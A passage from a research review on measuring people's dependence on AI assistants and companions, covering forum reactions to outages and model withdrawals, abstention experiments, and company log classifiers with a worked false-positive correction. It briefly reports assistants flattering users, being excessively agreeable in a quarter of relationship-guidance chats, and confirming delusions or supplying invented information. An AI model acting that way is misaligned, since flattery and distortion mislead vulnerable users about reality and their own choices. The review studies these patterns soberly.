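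Forum posts can also reveal forms of dependence that standard questionnaires overlook. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) describes Reddit users who take moral and religious questions to chatbots, sometimes in place of a religious authority. A survey item about relying on AI "too much" would not identify this kind of decision delegation. Researchers could use such posts to write new survey questions, or to train a classifier to recognize how people describe dependence in their own words.

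None of the studies can show how common these experiences are. Of the r/CharacterAI posts that researchers found by searching for words like "addict" and "quit", 18.9 per cent expressed frustration with the writer's own use and 4.7 per cent described a relapse, but these percentages cannot be applied to the forum as a whole. The 3,930 posts from the wider study make up 0.44 per cent of the original 895,600, but this does not mean that dependence is rare. Most of the other posts came from adults or were about something else, and a teenager who never mentions dependence may still be dependent. Namvarpour and colleagues describe their results as an interpretive map of the posts, not an estimate of prevalence.

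The choice of forum can change whether AI looks helpful. *The ChatGPT Effect* (Lee, Rheu and Zhuang, 2025) compared posts about AI and mental health from 14 AI communities and 18 mental health communities. The AI communities emphasised the benefits, while the mental health communities more often complained that conversations with AI lacked depth. A researcher who sampled only one kind could mistake its outlook for public opinion.

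## What happens when the assistant is taken away

Taking an assistant away tests dependence more directly than counting how often people use it, because it shows who struggles without it. Researchers have studied this through service outages, product changes, and studies that ask people to abstain. Outages come without warning but usually last only hours, while product changes can be permanent. In both cases, researchers mostly see the people who post about it. An abstention study can question everyone who takes part, but the participants know when they will get the assistant back.

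### Outages

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a Reddit forum for Character.AI users. The forum had about 2.5 million members, who wrote about 33 posts an hour when the service was running normally. During an outage on 10 June 2025, posting rose to more than 30 times that rate. The Institute found that negative posts spiked during outages, and that people described anxiety, depression or restlessness in large numbers of posts. Some mentioned lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, and others asked fellow users for support.

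Thirty times the normal rate is about 1,000 posts an hour. Even if a different person wrote each post, only about 0.04 per cent of members posted in that hour, and ten hours at the same rate would involve 0.4 per cent. The share of active users would be higher, because many members of a large forum no longer visit it. The Institute reports the number and tone of the posts, but not how many people wrote them.

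It also doesn't separate out the posts that only asked whether the service was down. There were probably many, since people search for "chatgpt down" to find out the same thing. But these questions would have to make up about 97 per cent of the posts for the rest to fall to the normal 33 an hour. If they made up 90 per cent, the other 100 posts would still be three times the usual number. Some of those could be jokes from bored users who had planned to spend the evening on Character.AI.

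The descriptions of withdrawal are better evidence, although the outage may not have caused everything they describe. A few hours without a chatbot can make someone restless but can't explain weeks of neglected schoolwork. Posts about neglect probably describe a habit that the outage made people notice.

A more useful measure would be the number of accounts that describe distress divided by the number of people who were using the app just before it failed. Only the company has the second number. Researchers could also look at outages of a popular game or a banking app to see how large a surge any broken service produces.

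### Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted with users began replying "let's change the subject". In late March the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

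*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums before and after the update.

| Measure | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
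| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The change to Replika clearly upset people, but five times as many posts mentioned refunds as mentioned mental health problems. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a program had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the writer's Replika, and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

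In the study, the share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. It fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction.

Disappointment is a poor sign of attachment. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. On a scale of 0 to 100, users rated their expected mourning at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. But they expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika, rating both at about 75. A classifier that counts disappointed posts could therefore misclassify annoyance as grief.

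In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different updates. Expected mourning averaged 51 among users who imagined that their companion had turned cold and 8 among those who imagined no change. The average was 39 when users imagined that the companion had turned cold but they could restore the old version. The experiment shows that a change in a companion's manner can cause people to expect grief, but the grief they imagine may differ from what they would feel.

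A later paper by the same group, which Boles (2026) describes in *Chatbot attachment issues*, added ChatGPT's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 and covered 54,861 posts. In the 30 days after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on Replika forums and from 20 to 33 per cent on ChatGPT forums. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20 per cent on Replika forums and 15 per cent on ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health.

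The larger rise for Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships, but the comparison with ChatGPT is doubtful. The daily counts in the earlier paper imply that Replika's negative share was about 25 per cent before the update, not 13. Replika's rise would then be 13 points, the same as ChatGPT's. The discrepancy may come from a different classifier or choice of dates.

The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* covers an analysis of 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, a movement to keep GPT-4o available. In these posts, users grieved for the model as they might for a dead friend. OpenAI restored access after the protests, then retired the model in February 2026. Four people with AI companions told Semafor for *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* that some users mourned it again.

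These users lost GPT-4o but still had ChatGPT, so their grief is a sign of emotional reliance on that model in particular. A programmer who can't work without AI might switch to GPT-5 without complaint, yet depend more on AI assistants in general than these users do. Reactions to product changes can reveal emotional reliance, but they often won't reveal decision delegation or daily-life substitution, because a different model can usually do the same job.

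### Thirty disruptions compared

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a pattern across many such events. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models, limits on chat and bans on younger users. Nineteen of these events had a clear date and enough Reddit activity to measure the response. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after.

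Programs labelled each post or comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts and loneliness. A word list measured how positive and how intense any grief-related language was. The researchers then fitted an interrupted time series to the daily results. In simplified form, the model for one event is:

y(t) = α + βt + λ₁M(t) + λ₂H(t) + λ₃A(t) + θD(t) + ψtD(t)

Here t is the number of days since the disruption, with negative values before it, and y(t) is the expected level of one outcome. For an outcome such as anxiety, y(t) is the logit of the share of posts that show it. D(t) is 0 before the disruption and 1 from the day it happens. α is the starting level, β is the trend before the disruption, θ is the sudden jump, and ψ is the change in trend afterwards.

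M(t), H(t) and A(t) are the same outcome measured on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They help remove changes that have nothing to do with AI companions, such as a rise in anxiety across Reddit after a national tragedy. The model estimates all the events together and pulls each estimate towards the average for similar events, which stops a small, noisy forum from having too much influence.

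| Outcome | Immediate change in an average disruption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | Odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | Odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
| Intensity of grief language | Up 0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.58 |

Two of the intervals include zero. Do and colleagues kept these results because their rule limits how many reported effects are expected to have the wrong sign, which is weaker than requiring every interval to exclude zero. They did not find a clear average rise in depression or loneliness.

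The effects are modest when measured as a share of posts. If 2 per cent of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5 per cent rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2 per cent. But if the forum also became four times as busy, as the Replika forums did, the number of such posts could grow from 20 a day to about 89.

The labels may be less reliable than the classifiers' accuracy of about 90 per cent in earlier tests suggests, because suicidal posts are rare. If 20 in 1,000 posts are suicidal and the program gets 10 per cent of each kind wrong, it will correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98. The classifiers also rely on words and short phrases, and users often describe losing a companion as a death. A post saying that a company "killed" someone's companion could therefore count as suicidal. The comparison forums can't correct for this because their users are not writing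 about losing a chatbot.

### Which disruptions drew worse reactions

Do and colleagues compared disruptions that cut off part of the relationship, such as a familiar model or intimate conversation, with those that left it intact. Cutting it off was associated with 45.6 per cent higher odds of suicidal expression and 35.2 per cent higher odds of loneliness at the moment of disruption. Where the company offered no practical help, such as exported chats, temporary access to the old version or refunds, the odds of loneliness were 49.2 per cent higher. These three differences are the best supported, since the intervals for the other immediate differences include zero.

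In the Reddit study, poor communication made no clear immediate difference, although signs of depression then grew faster. The study also found no clear difference for events that affected vulnerable groups, such as children. An experiment cited by Do and colleagues found that warning people in advance reduced feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. The Reddit study could easily have missed such an effect because it had only 19 events with which to separate four risk factors.

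Some of the reaction faded quickly. Stress fell by about 0.4 per cent a day relative to its earlier trend, which would cancel the initial rise in about 15 days. The data end after 14 days, so they can't show whether people recovered, found another companion or left the forum.

### The effect of choosing events that upset people

Do and colleagues included an event only if users had completely lost access to the companion or there was documented evidence of a negative reaction. Eleven of the 30 events were withdrawals or shutdowns, so most of the other 19 needed evidence of a negative reaction to be included. This inflates the average effect. Suppose companies make 100 changes, of which 20 raise signs of distress by 10 per cent and 80 have no effect. The true average is 2 per cent. If researchers find complaints about 18 of the harmful changes and 10 of the harmless ones, the average across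 those 28 will be 6.4 per cent.

The same rule probably makes one of the study's main comparisons understate the difference between the groups. The eight disruptions that left the relationship intact had to have drawn complaints to be included, while the 11 withdrawals and shutdowns, which all cut it off, did not. The milder group therefore contains only changes that people disliked, and adding the ones nobody noticed would probably widen the gap.

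Researchers could avoid the problem by studying every update in an app's version history, whether or not anyone complained. De Freitas and colleagues did this on a very small scale when they compared Replika's removal of erotic role-play with another update to the app.

Reviews of the research have a similar weakness. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, examined 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared, and rated 13 of them as high quality. But half were qualitative and none was a randomised experiment. The review also left out studies that were not about emotional dependence or grief, so it can't show how often people lose a companion and feel fine. Its conclusion that such losses "may be linked" to effects like those of a breakup is suitably cautious. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn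 (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, also found users who described grief comparable to losing a person, but they studied communities devoted to AI companions.

Forums can miss serious cases too. On 15 July 2026, at least two major Chinese platforms removed companions that users had created, as new rules on humanlike AI took effect. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), describes a restaurant owner who was still distracted a month later and read her old chats at night until she fell asleep. She had told nobody about the relationship. Other users protested, but said they were not emotionally dependent and were defending their digital intellectual property. The new rules forbid companies from encouraging emotional dependence, so admitting to it would have weakened the protesters' case. A classifier based on what these posts literally say would count the protesters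 as not dependent, and it would miss the restaurant owner because sheposted nothing.

### Four days without ChatGPT

People who choose to stop using an assistant may still find it hard. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI described feeling empty, lonely or guilty about abandoning their characters. The posts may underrepresent teenagers who stopped easily, since they had less reason to post.

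The diary study by Oh and colleagues shows what a practical form of dependence looks like from day to day. Its ten participants made an entry whenever they felt the urge to use a language model, with a minimum of five a day. They wrote 200 entries in four days, exactly the minimum, so the entry count is not a useful measure of how often they felt the urge. The interviews and the content of the diaries are more informative.

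Participants found web searches more work than they expected and underestimated how long their tasks would take. A private English teacher changed her schedule or worked overtime. Some accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who stopped trying to write perfect English to her professor. A junior developer described himself as someone who "can't even catch a bug".

Participants felt they were imposing when they asked other people for help. One feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks others what they could easily look up. Two who did ask people found their help better than the chatbot's. Several felt that the work they did alone was more their own.

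One participant compared losing the assistant to living without a dishwasher, and another to being without a car. These comparisons suggest that the loss was burdensome and inconvenient, which is enough to count as dependence even without an emotional bond. Pressure from others also mattered. One participant's professor had told him to use a language model to get paperwork over with. In a workplace that expects this speed, someone might be unable to give up the assistant even if they had kept all their skills.

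### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. The researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of whether they used other assistants on their phones.

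Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). This small effect would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also reported more social support and met more people in person. Their working hours, emotional state and broader well-being did not change noticeably. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

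When the researchers asked the two-week group about their social lives, 41.5 per cent of the answers described an improvement, 42.3 per cent little or no change, and 8.8 per cent a worse or mixed experience. In 7.7 per cent of answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. This is direct evidence that AI had replaced some human contact in daily life, since people resumed that contact when they lost access to the assistant. Renewed contact may not explain all of the fall in loneliness, as other participants mentioned having more free time or being more present in conversations.

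Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time they spent on it each day made no detectable difference. Daily minutes of use would therefore not have identified the people whose social lives changed most.

The logs also did not match participants' reports of their AI use afterwards. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. Either the change was too small to detect in this subset, or people overestimated how much they had changed their habits.

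The experiment probably excluded many of the most dependent users. Participants had to accept $40 a week to give up AI, so anyone who would have demanded $500 could not join. The amount each person demanded would have been a useful measure of how bad they expected the loss to be. Participants also used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

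Of the 306 people assigned to go two weeks without AI, 263 completed the final survey and 214 of those fully complied, or 70 per cent of the original group. Some of the rest may have found it too hard, but others could have had an urgent task at work or lost interest in the surveys. More people dropped out of the one-day group, which suggests that missing AI was not the main reason for leaving.

### How the average can improve while some people suffer

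Average loneliness can fall even when a minority of people are severely distressed. Suppose losing an assistant makes 5 per cent of people lonelier by one standard deviation and everyone else less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations. The average would still fall by 0.10, as it did in the experiment. In a group of 306, that minority would be about 15 people.

If severe reactions are rarer than this, an experiment can miss them even when a forum has many posts about them. Suppose one in 1,000 users is badly affected. A forum with 2.5 million members would include about 2,500 of them, more than enough to write every post in the busiest hour of the Character.AI outage. A random group of 306 users would have a 74 per cent chance of including none.

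The people and products also differed. The forum posts came from a community built around companion characters, while the experiment recruited people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The psychological review that Dolan describes concludes that people's involvement with AI varies widely, and the two kinds of study draw from different parts of that range. Unlike someone whose companion vanishes overnight, participants in the experiment also had time to prepare, received up to $80 for complying and knew exactly when the two weeks would end.

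Feeling less lonely also doesn't prove that someone wasn't dependent. A person can find it hard to give something up and still be better off without it, as many former smokers are. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness and working hours, but a person can work the same hours and produce worse work, as some of the diary participants did.

A study that recruited both companion-app users and people who use AI for work could compare how the two groups react to losing access under the same conditions. It would need to ask about distress and difficulty every day from the start, and report how many people reacted badly as well as the average reaction. It would also need to follow up with everyone who dropped out, because the most dependent participants may be the first to leave.

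## What AI companies count in their own logs

Researchers studying outages and product changes can count the people who complain, but not the people who were using the service. AI companies know both numbers and can calculate a rate, because their logs record who used an assistant, when, and what they wrote. Users also appear in the logs without having to write about their habits in public, which removes one of the main biases of forum data. However, each company's logs cover only its own products, and the company decides what to count and publish.

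### Counting without reading

Companies want to study conversations without having staff read them. A researcher therefore writes a definition, such as "the user expresses affection for the assistant", and a language model labels each conversation in a large sample by whether it fits. The researcher sees only the totals, sometimes with short summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Company researchers usually can't read the conversations their classifiers label, which protects users but makes mistakes harder to find. Forum researchers can check a label by reading the post, but company researchers usually have to test a classifier on other conversations, such as public collections or chats that users agreed to share.

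The result also depends heavily on the unit counted. Suppose that 100 people each send 100 messages in a week, and ten of them each send two messages about being lonely. The company could report that 10 per cent of users wrote about loneliness or that 0.2 per cent of messages were about it.

### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined company logs with a survey and an experiment. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers covered loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and potential dependence. The other 20 covered specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name, and ran only if a related broad classifier had given a positive result. The analysis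 was limited to English.

The researchers compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud. One was a random sample of voice users, and the other was "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Neither group represents ChatGPT users in general.

Even among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The classifiers regularly detected emotional cues in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they detected them in more than half of conversations. These users would barely affect an average across the whole platform.

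When the researchers followed power users over time, the share of conversations with emotional cues mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small group. Some of the falls may be an artefact of when people entered the power-user group. They joined on an unusually busy day, and if they also wrote more emotionally on such days, their later conversations would look calmer even if nothing had changed.

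A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, which the team could link to the logs. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often. This is some of the best evidence that a log-based measure matches what people report about themselves, but it is narrower than the survey's size suggests, because only about 400 respondents held most of their conversations in English. Respondents also chose to take part, and someone can consider ChatGPT a friend without finding it hard to give up.

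The experiment was the 28-day trial from which Shi and colleagues took their figures on people's preference for talking to an AI. Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant a type of conversation and either text or one of two voice personalities. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users' conversations were more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, so an analyst with only the logs might have wrongly concluded that using voice made conversations more emotional.

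Participants who used ChatGPT most tended to finish with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use, and to socialise less. The correlation between total time and change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation. The correlation also can't show which came first, because participants chose how much extra time to spend. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot.

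The trial's classifiers were also more likely to mislabel long conversations as emotional, because a single flagged message was enough for the whole conversation to count. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 500, it will wrongly flag about 1 per cent of five-message conversations but 18 per cent of 100-message ones. Phang and colleagues point out this bias and adjust for it in a separate analysis.

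### 1.9 per cent of messages, 0.15 per cent of users

The main source on ChatGPT's consumer service as a whole is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and the Harvard economist David Deming. They used an automated system to sort a representative sample of conversations. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

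Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT use, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4 per cent. An earlier *Harvard Business Review* article, based on forum posts, had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI.

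The 1.9 per cent figure is a narrow measure of emotional reliance because each message could have only one topic. A request to improve a letter to an estranged father, for example, might count as writing. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9 per cent is about 48 million messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which announced the study, uses a different classification of the same data. It puts 11 per cent of messages under "Expressing", which includes personal reflection, exploration and play, 49 per cent under "Asking" and 40 per cent under "Doing". In a separate study of donated chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), expressive conversations grew to a fifth or more of use.

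The logs provide less evidence of the other forms of dependence. The "Asking" category includes requests for advice, but most people who ask a question are not leaving a decision to ChatGPT. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14 to 24 per cent in a year, as it would if people were replacing web search with ChatGPT, but the logs don't show whether those users searched the web less.

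OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) comes closer to measuring emotional reliance. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. That is stricter than "would miss it if it stopped", so it would leave out many people who rely on ChatGPT for comfort and are otherwise doing well.

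Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million people. About a fifth of their messages would show attachment if they sent as many as the average user, or 4 per cent if they sent five times as many. Either way, most of their messages probably look ordinary.

The estimate also covers only one week. For a stable set of users, the share who show attachment at some point in a year could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if the same people do so every week, to about 7.8 per cent, if a completely different group does so each week. A company could find the actual figure by following accounts for longer. Whether the same people show attachment each week matters because a bad week after a breakup is much weaker evidence of dependence than a year of exclusive attachment.

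### How Anthropic rates a conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone values.

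A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233, or 7.35 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three measure disempowerment potential, and four measure circumstances that might make it more likely.

| Scale | What a severe rating means | Moderate or severe, as a share of the sample |
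|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 0.48% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 0.53% |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions across areas of life | 0.88% |
| Authority projection | The user treats the assistant as a supreme authority | 0.04% |
| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the assistant | 0.28% |
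| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the assistant | 0.26% |
| Vulnerability | The user is in crisis or has severely reduced capacity | 2.08% |

Each percentage is the number of conversations Sharma and colleagues grouped for closer study, divided by the size of the whole sample. The percentages are therefore approximate, and would be too low if the grouping left some conversations out. Severe ratings were much rarer. Reality distortion, the most common kind of severe disempowerment potential, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and severe vulnerability appeared in about 0.3 per cent.

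The researchers also looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually occurred. They found reality distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and action distortion, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written, in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

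Action distortion is close to decision delegation. Its most common form was complete scripting, where people asked for the exact words to send to a partner or an employer and appeared to use them unchanged. Some asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software made up about 40 per cent of all use, which lowers the overall rate. A service with fewer programmers could have a higher rate even if its assistant behaved identically.

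The scale for reliance and dependency is unusually close to this report's definition of dependence. Its instructions tell the model to focus on one question: "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" At the mild level, the user checks the assistant habitually or feels some discomfort without it but still functions. At the moderate level, the user has difficulty functioning and feels distress without it. The instructions say that long conversations, frequent sessions and finding the assistant helpful are not evidence of dependence.

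A transcript exists only when the assistant is available, so the classifier can detect dependence only if a user mentions it, for example by describing panic during an outage or worrying about message limits. The student in the Korean diary study who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT would probably be rated "none", because students don't usually mention this when they ask for code. The classifier's instructions also exclude extensive technical use without emotional dependence. The 0.26 per cent figure therefore measures the dependence that users express, which is mostly emotional or everyday, and is weak evidence about practical dependence at work.

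### A trend drawn from user ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not use them to look back over a year. Instead, they used conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. The share with moderate or severe ratings on the other four scales also rose, particularly for vulnerability. Signs of actual disempowerment increased that summer too, but fell towards the end. The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the new models are unlikely to fully explain it.

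People choose which conversations to rate, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the ratings may over-represent problematic ones. The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 involve worrying reliance and many of the other 970 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model then makes fewer mistakes and people rate only 470 other conversations, the share involving worrying reliance doubles from 3 to 6 per cent, although the number is still 30.

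Conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships became more common, but the researchers ruled this out as the explanation because disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects. Other possible explanations include users becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people starting to give ratings. Anthropic could settle some of this by repeating the December 2025 analysis on ordinary conversations every few months with the same classifier.

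### Why most flags can be false

Every figure in these studies depends on a classifier, and false positives can outnumber true ones when the thing being counted is rare, as with suicidal posts after a disruption. Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes: sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases it doesn't flag.

An assistant might have 1 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent of whom are heavily attached to it. A classifier that identifies these users with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent would be excellent for most purposes.

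| | Heavily attached | Not heavily attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,993 | 6,343 |

The classifier flags 0.63 per cent of users, more than four times the true share, and about four in five of those flags are false. In a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI compares the problem to a highly accurate test for a rare disease that still flags more healthy people than sick ones.

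A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the total even though it can't tell which individual flags are wrong. If p is the true share and r is the share flagged, then:

r = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

p = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

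In the example, this gives:

p = (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.00134 / 0.895 ≈ 0.0015

This correction recovers the true 0.15 per cent, but only if the company knows the specificity very accurately. The next table shows the results when the company assumes a specificity of 99.5 per cent and the true value is slightly different.

| Actual specificity | Share of users flagged | Corrected estimate | True share |
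|---|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.73% | 0.26% | 0.15% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 99.6% | 0.53% | 0.04% | 0.15% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity can move the estimate from 0.15 per cent to 0.04 or 0.26. To measure a specificity of 99.5 per cent to within a tenth of a point, with 95 per cent confidence, a company would have to check about 19,000 users who are not heavily attached.

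In its announcement, OpenAI gives neither sensitivity nor specificity and doesn't say whether 0.15 per cent is a raw or a corrected figure. If it is the raw share of users flagged, specificity must be at least 99.85 per cent, because otherwise false flags alone would exceed 0.15 per cent of users. OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate that may change materially.

Sharma and colleagues published a test of their classifier in which one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. This suggests that the classifier applies the scales reasonably well, but 50 conversations are far too few to confirm a rate of 0.076 per cent.

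The screening step helps because an ordinary conversation is falsely flagged only if it passes both models. But about 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion, and if the second model wrongly gave that rating to 1 per cent of the 110,233 it examined, it would produce about 1,100 false severe ratings. A test on 50 conversations can't rule this out, because even if it found no false severe ratings, the true error rate could be nearly 6 per cent. Many of the errors would probably be moderate cases rated one level too high, so "moderate or severe" is likely to be a more reliable category.

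The scale for authority projection was meant to find users who put Claude in charge of them, but it also flagged other conversations by mistake. In the second most common pattern among 539 flagged conversations, users wanted Claude to behave as their servant. Some flags came from comments in computer code such as "Problem solved, my master".

False flags also make trends harder to detect. If the true share of attached users in the earlier example doubled from 0.15 to 0.30 per cent, the share flagged would rise only from 0.63 to 0.77 per cent. A fall in specificity from 99.5 to about 99.37 per cent would produce the same increase with no change in attachment. New slang, a popular role-play game or a new version of the classifier could easily cause such a fall. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep changing.

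### What happens outside the chat

A company's logs record only what people do with its own product. If someone used ChatGPT for work and Replika for companionship, OpenAI's logs would show frequent use but no emotional reliance. Someone who switches to another company's assistant looks the same in the logs as someone who has stopped using assistants altogether. The study by Chatterji and colleagues covers only consumer plans, so it also omits accounts provided by employers, where practical dependence may be strongest.

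Most classifiers examine one conversation at a time. Sharma and colleagues could not follow users across conversations, but someone who asks one small question in each of 40 conversations may be more dependent than someone who has one long talk about a crisis. OpenAI describes a similar problem in its work on self-harm and harm to others, where signals can be subtle and spread across messages.

Logs provide particularly little evidence of whether people follow the advice they get. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 6 per cent of these, the user asked what to do about something in their personal life. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76 per cent of these requests.

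The 6 per cent figure is a share of sampled conversations, and the share of users who ask for guidance could be higher. If 30 per cent of users asked for guidance in one out of five of their conversations, sampling one random conversation from each user would also give 6 per cent. Users who ask for guidance may still make the decision themselves. In 22 per cent of cases, people mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, including from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

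That second gap makes it hard to tell when an assistant has replaced a professional. Some users told Claude that they could not get or afford one. For them, Claude may have replaced anxious searching online, or nothing at all. Someone who used to consult a lawyer and now asks Claude instead would look almost the same in the logs.

### The companies' stake in the numbers

AI companies benefit from heavy use of their products and have reasons to avoid evidence that it is harmful. OpenAI has reported that a court coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. A high estimate of emotional attachment could help the plaintiffs. OpenAI published its 0.15 per cent estimate in an announcement about improvements to ChatGPT, where it also reported that responses falling short of its standards on emotional reliance had dropped by about 80 per cent. When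 it announced the usage study, OpenAI said that access to AI should be a basic right and called self-expression a niche use.

None of this shows that the figures are wrong, and some of them are unflattering to the companies that published them. OpenAI published a percentage that works out to more than a million people a week who might be unhealthily attached to its product. Anthropic reported that Claude was excessively agreeable in 25 per cent of conversations in which people asked for relationship guidance.

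Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that uses ratings to train its models could therefore end up rewarding the behaviour it is trying to measure. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such responses.

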